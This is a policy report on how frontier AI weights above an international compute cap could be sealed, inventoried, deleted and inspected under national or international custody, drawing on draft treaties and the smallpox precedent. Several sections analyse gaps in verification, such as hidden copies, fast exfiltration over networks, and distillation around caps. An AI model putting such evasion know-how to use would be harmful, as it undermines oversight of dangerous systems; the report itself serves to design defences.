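# National or international custody of frontier AI weights kept above a compute cap

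## What is kept above the cap, and who could keep it

Custody of frontier AI weights means the safekeeping of powerful AI models that an international agreement no longer allows anyone to run. It would be needed if states agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI. Such a limit would stop companies from training new models above it, but would not affect the models they had trained before the agreement. The parties would have to decide whether to delete each of those models, leave it in use or lock it away. A locked-away model could be held by the company that trained it, that company's government, an international body, or a group of states that could open it only together.

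No agreement on custody of frontier AI weights exists, and none is close. In September 2026, Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for incidents, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, but Udinmwen noted that neither side explained how that would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The evidence on custody therefore comes from draft treaties, research on verification, and the ways states have kept other dangerous or valuable things.

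### Weights, compute and the cap

A current AI model consists of weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on licensing frontier AI, points out that the weights fit in what is essentially a single computer file. Anyone who obtains the file is in much the same position as the developer, without having spent the hundreds of millions of dollars that training can cost.

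The file is also small. The weights of the top openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to be able to halt the race to superhuman AI. Barnett adds that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation) to train but then runs on a single cluster of a few. The number is higher for Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, recommends sixty-four or more chips to serve it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI. Even so, running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, which is why a stolen or hidden file matters so much.

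Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a whole training run, from FLOPS, the number a machine performs each second. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the total FLOP anyone may use to train a model. Treaty drafters use this measure because they can count operations in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists.

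Several laws already contain compute thresholds that developers may exceed if they meet certain duties, whereas a cap would require them to stop at the limit. Under the EU's AI Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A former US executive order required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

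The draft treaty most relevant to custody is also from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's calculation, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower figure in about a week and the upper one in two years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight other proposals, with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Because that range is a thousandfold, the number of models above the cap depends heavily on which figure negotiators choose.

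### What a low cap leaves behind

An over-cap model is one that a developer trained before the agreement with more computation than the cap now allows. Scher and colleagues set their cap below the frontier at the time, as a margin of safety against better training methods. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computation. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models over the cap by mid-2025.

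They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for a limit below what states already have. The treaty is a good precedent for the limit but a poor one for disposal, because a scrapped battleship is visibly gone, whereas a hidden copy of deleted weights could remain.

Many over-cap models cannot be taken into custody because their developers published the weights, and thousands of people may have downloaded them. Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot prevent the use of these models. They propose instead to limit further training of pre-agreement models to 10^23 FLOP, so that people could run the old models but not greatly improve them. Custody applies to models whose developers kept the weights private. These could become sealed weights, which are stored so that nobody can run or copy them without breaking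 a physical or cryptographic barrier. Sealing a model achieves little if people can freely download an equally capable one.

### Why anyone would need to lock a model away

MIRI's draft lets companies keep running their existing models and does not require any weights to be sealed. Inspectors check only that the chips are not being used to train forbidden new models. Scher and colleagues allowed continued use because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for that use to bring superintelligence substantially closer.

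The same authors say that if that judgement failed, the rules would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. This would apply once somebody had trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, or one that could automate much of AI research. Barnett turns this into a test, under which a model counts as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop another model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either.

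Controlling use is much harder than controlling training. Inspectors would have to detect forbidden tasks as they run, or verify that every chip runs only approved models. They would also have to cover every cluster large enough to run a dangerous model, which can be small. The MIRI draft leaves groups of chips equivalent to sixteen H100s or fewer unmonitored, and Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

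Sealing guards the weights themselves. If they exist only in one or two known places and cannot run there, inspectors can watch those places as well as the world's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which the weights stay in a few data centres while in use, under strong security that another party can verify. The paper warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Sealing could not replace chip monitoring altogether, because a copy that got out before the weights were sealed would still run.

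The need for custody depends on whether any over-cap model is dangerous on the day the agreement takes effect. MIRI judged in 2025 that none would be. In 2026, Barnett still treated existing systems as safe to run, but warned that companies were racing to automate AI research and that their models could soon become catastrophically dangerous. If even one such model exists when the agreement takes effect, negotiators can't simply adopt the 2025 rule.

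### Why states might keep the weights

Deletion looks like the obvious answer. The trouble is that a state which deletes a model cannot prove it. Training spreads the weights over many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions along the way, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government could therefore destroy a valuable model in good faith and get little trust in return. (Sealing suffers from the same doubt about hidden copies, but at least the state still has the model.)

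A state that kept weights above the cap would be keeping them partly as insurance. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises governments to retain lawfully obtained weights, and the chips to run them, in case a foreign supplier cuts off access. The same argument applies if a rival cheats on a cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how long states would need to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A state with sealed weights and existing chips could get its old model running again in much less time.

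The best argument against keeping the weights is that a state able to reopen its best model quickly in an emergency could also reopen it quickly to cheat, and its rivals know this. A stock of sealed weights shortens everyone's warning time, so who holds them matters more than it would for an archive, for example.

States might also keep models above the cap for research. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift their restrictions after researchers have spent years building a record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Some of that work would presumably require studying powerful models. An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would set up an international agency to research highly powerful systems, yet it would oblige states to prohibit the possession and transfer of any system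 above 10^24 FLOP. It has no exception for existing models or for a custodian, so, read literally, it would let a state neither keep an over-cap model nor hand it over.

Another reason to keep the weights is the money already spent on them. Even now, developers do not always treat old models as waste. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is exploring whether to keep select models available after their retirement. But a sealed model loses value over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues put the reduction at threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, somebody could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or just over one year at the sixtyfold rate. MIRI's draft would restrict AI research partly to slow this down,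 and the better those restrictions work, the longer the sealed weights stay both valuable and dangerous.

Finally, the cap may rise. Finke expects an agreement to relax in gradual steps, each of which could bring some sealed models back under the cap and into lawful use. Finke surveyed past arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that set specific criteria for ending it, so a custodian would have to plan for a term of unknown length.

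### Four powers that "custody" runs together

Custody covers at least four powers, and a treaty could give each to a different body. Possession is physical control of the devices that store the weights. Ownership is legal title, which determines who may sell or license the model and who can claim compensation for losing its use. The power to open is the power to turn the sealed file back into a running model, which in practice takes both a decryption key and enough chips. The power to inspect is the right to check that the seal is intact and all the devices are present, which need not include the right to read their contents.

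Suppose a Californian developer delivers the drives holding its model's weights to an international authority in Geneva. The authority then possesses the weights, but the developer still owns them. If the developer kept the only key, the authority cannot decrypt them. If the authority has the key but no data centre, it can decrypt the weights but cannot run the model. Chinese inspectors might visit every month to count the drives and examine the seals without learning anything about the model.

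Existing proposals separate some of these powers. The MIRI draft lets data centres stay privately owned while inspectors monitor them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body holds the key. The developer keeps the encrypted weights and can test the model in an approved environment, but cannot release it without permission.

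Model locking falls short of a seal in two ways. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that it does not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. It also has to be in place during training, and an over-cap model has by definition already been trained, so a custodian would have to encrypt weights that had already existed in readable form, perhaps in many places.

### Five possible arrangements

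We found no published proposal that compares custodians for sealed weights, though one may exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest. They name a national regulator, a treaty organisation and a consortium of safety evaluators as possible holders of the key, and mention that several parties could hold it jointly, but they do not ask which would be best. None of the policy categories in Koopmanschap and Barten's review deals with who should hold existing weights, but the review covers technical measures and leaves out papers on the design of institutions, so this is only partial evidence that no such comparison exists.

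*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions, considers where weights should be kept. It describes a joint project of allied states that trains a frontier model, then either gives users remote access to it or transfers the weights to licensed bodies in each member country. The paper compares part of this scheme to President Eisenhower's 1950s proposal for an international "nuclear bank" with custody of fissile material. The joint project's keepers, though, would distribute access to a model everybody wants to use, while a custodian of sealed weights has to refuse access.

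The weights could be kept under five arrangements. The table omits ownership because the developer could keep legal title under any of them.

| Arrangement | Who possesses the weights | Who could open them | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under inspection | The company that trained the model | The company, by breaking the seal | Foreign or international inspectors |
| Host government under inspection | A state agency | The government, by breaking the seal | Foreign or international inspectors |
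| International authority on the host's soil | The authority, in the developer's country | The authority; the host state, if it seizes the site and obtains the key | The member states |
| International authority in a third country | The authority, outside the developer's country | The authority; the third country, if it seizes the site and obtains the key | The member states |
| Divided custody | Any of the holders above | Only a set number of parties acting together | All the parties |

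The first two rows are forms of national custody. Inspectors face either a company, which answers to its own country's courts and police, or a government agency, which has the state's support if it decides to break the seal. The next two rows are forms of international custody, and they differ in whose police could enter the site. Divided custody is mainly a rule about opening the weights. Each party holds a share of the key, but somebody must still store the encrypted file, so divided custody can be added to any of the other four.

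## Finding and declaring every copy before sealing

Before a custodian can seal an over-cap model, the developer has to account for every copy of it. The developer lists the copies, records a fingerprint of each file, seals one copy and deletes the rest. Inspectors then check the deletion. The list matters most, because nobody will delete a copy that is missing from it, and inspecting the seal later won't reveal the omission.

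### Listing the copies

A frontier model exists in many copies and versions. Developers keep checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training), backups, compressed versions that need less computing power to run, and fine-tuned versions, which are trained further for a particular task or customer. The servers that run the model for users also hold copies, and some of those servers may belong to cloud providers in other countries.

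Negotiators would have to decide which checkpoints count. One workable rule is to count any checkpoint saved after training passed the cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, this would cover nearly every checkpoint from a run of 10^26 FLOP, which crosses the cap after 1% of its training.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to register its larger chip clusters, with their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and would require an update at least every 90 days. States would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and could destroy them only under supervision. Most of these rules could also apply to a register of weights, but inspectors would have no independent total to compare it with. They can check a chip register against sales records, but a developer can copy a file without anybody else recording it.

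The nearest substitute is a second declaration, in which cloud providers list the developer's files they store. Inspectors could compare the two declarations, which would expose honest mistakes and lies told by only one side. They would miss a copy that the developer and the provider had agreed to leave out.

### What a hash proves

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same hash. The developer would give inspectors the hash of every listed file, which commits the developer to those exact files without revealing their contents. If inspectors recompute the hash of a sealed file years later and it matches, the file is unchanged.

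A matching hash proves only that the sealed file hasn't changed. A developer could seal an older, weaker model, or even random numbers, and the hash would still match every year. Inspectors therefore need separate evidence that the sealed file is the model on the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests hashing the weights inside a protected area of the chip while the model is running, and comparing the result with the hash taken during testing. This would have to happen before the developer takes the model out of service, because it requires a running copy. The paper estimated in 2024 that this technology was one to four years away, and said it was unclear whether existing chips were secure enough for it. Inspectors could also re-run parts of the original training and check that they lead to the same weights.

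A hash does not show that no other copy exists, because copying a file leaves the original and its hash unchanged. Cloud providers could search their storage for files whose hashes are on the list, which would probably turn up some forgotten backups. But someone hiding a copy could encrypt it or change a single number in it, and the search would miss it.

### Deleting the rest and checking the deletion

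The developer should seal one copy before deleting the others, since a faulty drive could otherwise destroy the model for good. Deletion is difficult because an ordinary delete command usually removes the entry that points to a file but leaves the data in place, and flash drives often keep old data in areas the user cannot reach. *Security of IoT Device* (2022), a paper on flash memory, concludes that reading every physical block of the drive is the most reliable check, but far too slow and expensive for practical use.

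The simplest way to deal with drives that hold only the weights is to shred them while inspectors watch, since drives are cheap compared with a frontier model. Shredding works less well in a cloud data centre, where pieces of the weights may be spread across many drives that also hold other customers' data.

Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. The operator encrypts the data from the start and later destroys the key, which leaves the data unreadable wherever it is stored. *MemTrust* (2026) describes such a design for the stored memories of AI systems, with a separate key for each item, so that an operator can delete a single item immediately without overwriting petabytes of storage. The same method could work for weights, but only if nobody had ever stored them unencrypted or kept the key. A key is a few dozen characters long, so it is even easier to hide than the weights file.

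Researchers have also developed proofs of secure erasure, in which a device shows that it has overwritten its own memory. In the simplest protocol from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024), the inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then requests randomly chosen blocks and times the replies. A device that kept its old contents would have no room for the random data. It could fetch the answers from an accomplice elsewhere, but its replies would arrive too late. Most earlier protocols of this kind fail if the device can get outside help.

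*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compared several of these protocols and found that those that have a formal security proof and tolerate outside help do not guarantee almost complete erasure under realistic conditions. This is a serious problem for malware, which can survive in a tiny part of memory, but probably matters less for weights, because a small fragment of a model will not run. A protocol would still have to guarantee erasure of a large share of the memory, since somebody could compress a model to about a quarter of its size and keep that. Bursuc and colleagues also designed their protocols for cheap, simple devices, so inspectors would need something much larger for a data centre.

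Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the device that produced it. If the developer declares 500 drives and inspectors verify that all 500 are blank, they have learned nothing about an undeclared 501st. This is why Barnett can call verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even though anyone can destroy a drive.

### How quickly a copy can leave

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 1-gigabit-per-second line would transmit it in about 4.4 hours, and a 100-gigabit line, typical at the edge of a data centre, in less than three minutes.

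Compressing the weights to one byte per parameter halves these times and makes the copy easier to run. The compressed model would need about 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory, so it would fit on the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, which has 1,280. A model with several trillion parameters would not fit, so the danger of a hidden copy depends partly on the model's size.

Developers can slow copying by controlling what leaves their data centres. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting and monitoring every outbound channel, so that large-scale copying is easy to notice or hard to do, and reports that Anthropic uses such limits. These limits cannot stop leakage entirely, because a model in service has to send out answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that checking those answers can limit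 the leak but not remove it.

An agreement could go further and let outsiders audit the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affected 0.1% of the records.

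The chance of catching a stolen model this way depends on how often the auditor checks. On a fully used 100-gigabit line, a 2-terabyte copy makes up about 0.2% of one day's traffic, so 3,200 checks that day would almost certainly find part of it (assuming records of similar size). The copy is only about 0.0005% of a year's traffic, and 3,200 checks spread over the year would have less than a 2% chance of finding it. Frequent auditing could therefore make the network a poor way to steal a model. However, Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring of the site to others, and someone could still carry a drive out.

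More seriously, all these controls work only from the day someone installs them. A state that wanted to keep a hidden copy would most likely make it during the negotiations, when copying the file broke no rule. Inspectors could ask for old network logs, but the developer wrote those logs and may not have kept them.

### What inspectors and insiders can find

Arms inspectors usually look for large objects. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, because the buildings are big and use a lot of electricity. But a copy of the weights can sit on an unplugged drive in a cupboard, and inspectors would need a tip to find it.

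Even with a tip, inspectors might arrive too late. The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but a 1-gigabit line could send out five copies of the model. Each inspection also needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. These rules may be adequate for chips, which are hard to move in a day, but inspectors looking for weights would need the power to cut a site's network connections immediately.

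Large AI projects involve many people who could tip off inspectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, where they could read their employer's declarations and point out anything false. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. An engineer who looks after storage could, for example, notice that a backup site is missing from the list of copies. Scher and colleagues would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and would void any contract that forbids whistleblowers to speak.

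Nobody has a reason to lie about a copy that was simply forgotten, as smallpox vials were for decades in an American laboratory, so whistleblowers and interviews should work well for finding such copies. They should work less well for copies hidden deliberately, because one trusted administrator could copy the finished file, whereas training a frontier model takes hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues concede that methods relying on staff are unlikely to be robust against small-scale use of a frontier model, since so few people need to know about it. They also expect automation to mean that AI development involves fewer people, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

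Chip monitoring cannot find a stored copy of the weights, but it might reveal somebody running one. Small-scale use is again hard to detect. Baker and colleagues think that sensors measuring power use would probably miss it, because the extra consumption could fall within the margin of error. They are more hopeful about security features built into chips and about devices that read the data passing between chips. Either might show that a model has stayed where it should be, for instance by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the hardware checks a treaty would need most are the least mature. One of them, a tamper-resistant counter of a chip's operations, would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough.

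### Public weights and distilled models

The register should mark models with public weights as released, so that inspectors do not spend time on them. Private versions of these models are different, because further training may have improved them considerably, and those improvements can still be sealed.

The parties would also need to stop the list from shrinking while they negotiate. A developer that expected to lose its model could publish the weights the week before the agreement took effect, and nobody could reverse that. An interim ban on publishing over-cap weights, starting when talks begin, would prevent this with few drawbacks.

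Distilled models are harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and the smaller model picks up some of the larger one's abilities. Its weights are new, so no hash connects it to the original. Training it may also have taken less computation than the cap allows, in which case the developer may lawfully keep running it after the original has been locked away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and fine-tuning among the ways around compute thresholds, and finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking for them.

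Once the large model is sealed, developers can distill from it only by using answers they have already saved. Negotiators could require developers to declare those answers and every model trained on them. Inspectors would have trouble verifying the declaration, since saved answers look like any other text. If a distilled model were nearly as capable as the original, there would be little reason to pay for sealing the original.

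### How much the choice of custodian can achieve

The possibility of a hidden copy limits what any custodian can achieve. Let h be the chance that a hidden copy exists and s the chance that a host state seizes the sealed copy, and suppose that either event leads to forbidden use. If there is no hidden copy, forbidden use happens only if a state seizes the sealed copy. The total chance of forbidden use is therefore h + (1 − h)s, which is at least h however well the custodian protects the sealed copy.

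The table applies the formula to three custodians, one with a 10% risk of seizure, one with a 2% risk and an imaginary one with no risk. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured either chance.

| Chance of a hidden copy | Total if seizure risk is 10% | Total if seizure risk is 2% | Total if seizure risk is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 31.4% | 30% |
| 2% | 11.8% | about 4% | 2% |

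When a hidden copy is unlikely, moving to the safer custodian removes about two-thirds of the total risk. When the chance of a hidden copy is 30%, the same move still lowers the total risk by 5.6 percentage points, but that is only about 15% of it, and even a perfect custodian would leave the total at 30%. Reducing the chance of a hidden copy from 30% to 20% while keeping the weaker custodian would lower the total by nine points.

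The formula overstates the risk because some hidden copies would never run, whether because their owners had forgotten them or because chip monitoring deterred anyone from using them. If only half of them ever ran, a 30% chance of a hidden copy would mean a 15% chance of one that runs. The formula also understates the risk because it covers only one model. With ten over-cap models and an independent 2% chance of a hidden copy for each, the chance of at least one hidden copy is about 18%.

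Searches that find nothing lower h, the chance of a hidden copy, by less than one might hope. If h starts at 30% and inspectors would find a hidden copy half the time, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 18%. If they would find one only a tenth of the time, h falls to about 28%. Lowering h to 2% would require about a 95% chance of finding any copy that existed, and none of the methods above comes close to that for a file on an unplugged drive. A low h is more plausible for a model that its developer kept encrypted in a few closely monitored data centres from the beginning, but few models trained before an agreement are likely to qualify.

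The choice of custodian can also change h. A state that does not expect to get its model back from a foreign custodian has a reason to hide a copy at home. In the first row of the table, moving to the safer custodian stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of a hidden copy from 30% to about 36%. In the second row, the break-even point is about 10%. A state has less reason to hide a copy under national custody, because the sealed copy stays on its own territory, but a hidden copy would still let it use the model without visibly breaking a seal. Negotiators comparing custodians should therefore consider how honestly each state would declare its copies under each arrangement, as well as the risk of seizure. A custodian with a somewhat higher risk of seizure could be the better choice if states trust it enough to declare every copy.

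## Leaving the weights with the developer or its government under inspection

States would accept national custody most easily, because each would keep its own models at home. Each would also have less reason to hide a second copy. But the host state's police and soldiers would control the building, so inspectors could report it being opened but could not prevent it.

### Choosing the site and closing it

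The parties would begin by registering a storage site. A sealed model needs no AI chips, so the site can be a locked room rather than a data centre. If the site is far from any AI chips, a thief has to move the model before running it. Inspectors also need to get there quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large chip cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and the same standard would suit a storage site.

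The drives should sit unplugged in a room with no network connection. Inspectors would do better to guard the drives and make sure that nobody can connect anything to them than to search people at the exit, because a model with a trillion parameters fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Exit searches help more with weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could not go inside, but could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

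A vault in national custody has to be secured against the host country's own insiders, including the guards, administrators and officials whom ordinary security trusts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement, and here one of those states employs the guards. At a minimum, nobody should be able to enter the room alone, and opening the door should require one person from the host and one from the inspecting side. The paper lists protecting weights against theft among the measures whose development must start early. It also argues that physical access for inspectors can often make up for technology that is not ready, which is encouraging for a vault, where inspectors have only one room to watch.

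### Seals, cameras and resident inspectors

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last check, but it does not lock the container. The simplest kind is a wire closed with a uniquely marked metal cap, which inspectors examine on each visit. In a fibre-optic seal, light runs through a cable looped around the lid, and an electronic unit records when anyone cuts or unplugs the cable. Some seals can also send an alarm.

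This equipment is in routine use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, has more than 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors in place, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Rivals would still suspect each other's devices. The host might fear a hidden microphone, and the inspectors might fear that the host had learned to forge the seal. One remedy is for the inspectors to bring several identical units, let the host choose some at random to take apart, and install one of the others.

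Cameras have to record more often when guarding weights than when guarding nuclear fuel. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so copying a 2-terabyte model takes about five minutes. A camera that took a picture every ten minutes could miss the copying, though it might catch somebody opening or closing the enclosure. Continuous video avoids this problem and is affordable. The camera should cryptographically sign its recording so that the host cannot substitute old footage, and a loss of signal should count as an alarm.

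The agreement could also place inspectors permanently at the site. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Watching a vault day and night would take more people, because a week has 168 hours. Keeping one inspector there at all times requires a little over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for leave and illness. If two rival states each wanted their own inspector there, the site would need about ten, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

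Resident inspectors can learn a good deal from the people who work at a site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres and question them about their work. At a vault, the guards and electricians would probably notice unusual preparations before any sensor detected them.

Challenge inspections would mostly check buildings other than the vault, such as a data centre where somebody might be running a copy of the weights. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, and both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the team. At the vault, inspectors should have immediate access at any hour, because somebody could copy the weights in five minutes, long before the draft's 24-hour wait ended.

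### When a seal breaks

Seals also break by accident. Suppose a site has 20 seals and sensors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any year. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 18% a year and 87% over ten years. The parties should agree in advance on a procedure for handling alarms, because they will very likely need it. They could also put two independent systems on the same enclosure. A single failure would usually be a fault, but if both systems failed within the same hour, it would be hard to explain as an accident.

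A workable procedure might require the host to report any alarm within an hour and to leave the enclosure alone until inspectors from both sides have examined it. The host would also hand over its door records and recordings. Planned openings, for example to replace an ageing drive, would need advance notice and the presence of both sides. The MIRI draft's general dispute procedure gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is faster than the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but still much too slow for responding to a vault alarm.

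Investigating a broken seal is also harder for weights than for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh or count what is left to check whether any is missing. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so its hash would still match even if someone had taken a copy.

The parties would therefore have to decide how to treat an unexplained gap in the record. The safest rule would be to presume that somebody had copied the weights whenever the gap was long enough to do so, and to inspect the host's data centres immediately. An honest host would resent this after a power failure, but it could prevent most such gaps with backup batteries and a second camera, and the rule would give it a good reason to install them.

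### MIRI's draft as a model of rival inspection

The MIRI draft lets developers keep using their existing models, so it has no vault. But it puts inspectors from rival states inside national facilities, and several of its rules could be adapted to sealed weights.

The draft caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP, so a developer could not resume an old run and declare it a new one. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the developer's country must report the code, the data and the expected amount of computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. This applies in every member country, so a French company would need a Chinese and an American signature to train a medium-sized model in France.

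The signatures cover new training, not the use of old models. A custody agreement could require the same two signatures before anyone opened the enclosure. That requirement would be legally binding, but a host could still break the seal without them.

Another rule protects the developer by forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices or data from the facility. This rule would matter even more at a vault, where an inspector from a rival state would be near weights that the rival would want. The agreement should probably also bar inspectors from bringing any electronics into the room, except sealing equipment that the host has examined.

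The draft's rule on checkpoints would have to change. It requires a country, during monitored training, to give the agreement's technical agency copies of the model on request, including the finished version. That is reasonable for small new models the agency wants to test, but for an over-cap model it would create a second copy elsewhere that would also need guarding and could be stolen. If the agency needs to test a sealed model, it should do so at a monitored site in the host country, with both sides present, and take away only the results.

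If the agency cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This is the draft's closest equivalent to a seal. The principle also suits weights because it makes storage the default when inspectors are unsure.

The Executive Council sits above the inspectors, and the United States and China can each veto both its decisions and the technical agency's. For sealed weights, the effect of a veto depends on what happens if the council does nothing. If opening a model requires a decision, either country can keep it sealed, but if declaring a violation also requires one, either can block a finding that it broke a seal. The draft partly makes up for this by letting a state with credible evidence of a serious violation act on its own, subject to later review by the council. A custody agreement could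 instead have the inspectors publish the facts of every broken seal without needing the council's approval.

Inspectors could come from the rival state, an international agency or both. Rival inspectors have a strong motive to search thoroughly, and they report directly to a government that can respond. But the host will suspect them of spying and want to limit where they go. The draft therefore accepts less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Agency staff from neutral countries would be easier to admit. Other countries would also be more likely to believe their account of an ambiguous alarm than an American accusation or a Chinese denial. However, agency staff might be slower to accuse a powerful member that helps fund the agency.

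The draft uses both, and requires the agency to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. The same mixture would suit a vault. Rival inspectors could watch the door together while agency staff maintained the cameras and kept the official record, so that neither side controlled all the evidence.

### The two smallpox collections

The storage of smallpox virus is probably the closest precedent for national custody under international inspection. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, other laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two authorised collections. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is at the Vector laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia, where Russia moved it from Moscow in 1994. WHO teams inspect both laboratories, normally every two years, and a WHO committee reviews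 proposed research on the live virus.

Like weights, the virus can be copied. Anyone with a tiny sample can grow more, so a complete set of vials does not prove that nobody has taken any. WHO inspections concentrate on whether the laboratories are safe and secure. The arrangement has done well by that standard, with no known theft or escape of the virus from either collection in about four decades.

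The arrangement was supposed to be temporary. Experts advising the WHO proposed destroying both collections by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, later set the date at 30 June 1999, then allowed the two countries to keep the virus until 2002. It then extended this without a fixed date so that research on vaccines, drugs and tests could continue. The Assembly has repeatedly reaffirmed the goal of destruction, but as of 2025 both collections still existed and it had set no new date.

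Negotiators who agree to seal weights "for now" should expect something similar. Each time, the reasons for keeping the virus were respectable, and neither country wanted to give up its collection while the other kept one. An agreement could limit repeated extensions by requiring a new, unanimous decision for each one, with supervised deletion if the parties cannot agree. A state that wanted to keep its model could still refuse to comply, but it would have to do so openly.

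In July 2014, a US government scientist clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The virus in two of them could still grow. The room belonged to a Food and Drug Administration laboratory, which had no authority to keep the virus. Even careful inspectors in Atlanta could not have found the vials, because the building that held them was nearly a thousand kilometres away and nobody had thought to search it.

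Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the programme had produced smallpox virus by the ton as a weapon. If so, the Soviet Union was secretly violating the rules while serving as an authorised custodian of the virus, and inspecting the authorised freezer would not have exposed the violation.

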